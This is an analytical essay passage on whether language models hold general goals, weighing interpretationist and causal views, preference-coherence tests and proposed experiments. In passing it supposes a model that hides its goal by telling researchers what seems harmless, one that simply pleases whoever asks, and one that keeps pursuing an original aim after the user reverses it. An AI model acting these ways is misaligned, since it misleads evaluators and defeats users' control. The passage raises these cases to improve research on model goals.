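Suppose two models both favour libraries when they answer questionnaires, advise users and manage budgets. One uses the same internal valuation each time, while the other has a separate habit for each task. An interpretationist would say that both prefer libraries, but on the causal view the second model may have no general preference for them. If developers changed the first model's valuation, its behaviour should change in all three tasks, but they would have to change the second model's habits one by one. The two models might also behave differently in a fourth task.

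Goldstein and Levinstein apply both views to language models and reach no firm conclusion. They ask whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal, and find the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. They are much more confident that models represent the world. They treat representation mainly as a question about the underlying network, and dispositions to act mainly as a question about the chatbot built on it. Evidence that a network represents a value therefore can't replace evidence that the chatbot acts on it.

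Other philosophers take firmer positions. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that answers "A" hasn't stated a preference. Its answers could still be predictable, though, and a system that predictably chose dangerous actions would be a problem even if its words meant nothing.

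Both sides of the dispute need more than a questionnaire to establish whether a model has general goals. Interpretationists need to know whether a preference predicts behaviour in many contexts, and their opponents need to know whether it causes that behaviour.

### Could an incoherent model still pursue one goal?

Low coherence in these tests also doesn't show that a model lacks goals that hold across contexts. Suppose a model cares about only ten of the 500 outcomes in the questionnaire. It ranks those ten without error, but is indifferent between the others and chooses between them at random. Only 4,945 of the 124,750 pairs, or about 4%, include an outcome it cares about. Its held-out accuracy would be around 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5, or 52%, barely better than the 50.3% for the simulated coin-tosser. Its choices would contain many cycles, yet it could pursue its few goals in every context where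 they were relevant.

A single goal can also produce answers that change with the context. A model whose only goal was to please whoever was asking would rank a library above a swimming pool for a keen reader and below it for a keen swimmer. Researchers comparing the two conversations would conclude that its preferences were unstable, even though its goal had not changed. A model that hid its goal could give whatever answers it predicted the researchers would find harmless, and those answers might or might not be coherent.

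For example, a company board whose votes form cycles on minor matters may still pursue profit for decades, especially if it rarely faces those choices.

Incoherent answers are still not evidence of a hidden goal, since confusion, noise or position bias is usually a simpler explanation. But a coherence score, whether low or high, is poor grounds for deciding whether a model has goals. The questionnaire covers only the outcomes the researchers thought to include, and a goal that matters for safety might concern something else, such as the result of the model's current task.

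### Does general capability require general goals?

If coherence scores are weak evidence about goals in both directions, a rise in them can't show that general capability requires general goals. A rise would be equally consistent with capable models simply being better reference works. If the scores stopped rising, that wouldn't refute the claim either.

The better arguments for the claim rest on what capable systems have to do, such as dividing resources between many domains, and on how developers train them. Developers who reward models for results on long tasks may favour models that persistently pursue them. Such training could produce strong goals without making a model's choices between items such as kayaks and horses any more consistent.

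It could also produce a general ability to pursue goals that other people supply. A navigation app finds routes to almost any address without preferring one destination to another. The comparison is limited because the app's developers gave it a map, whereas a general agent has to form its own picture of the world and choose many intermediate aims. But an agent could choose those aims to serve the user's goal and drop them when the task ended.

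The disagreement then depends partly on what counts as a general goal. Someone could say that a model that always carries out its user's request has one very general goal, which is to do what users ask. That describes its behaviour fairly, and an interpretationist might accept it as literally true. But this goal is quite different from wanting a particular outcome in the world, because by itself it gives the model no reason to resist when the user changes the request. A model that wants a particular outcome may have a reason to keep working towards it after the request changes.

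Researchers could look for this difference without a questionnaire about outcomes. They could give models a long task, withdraw or reverse its aim halfway through, and record whether the models kept pursuing the original aim. If more capable models persisted more often, and for the same outcomes across unrelated tasks and users, that would be evidence of general goals. Researchers would have to exclude models that had missed the new instruction, for example by asking them to restate it before they continued.
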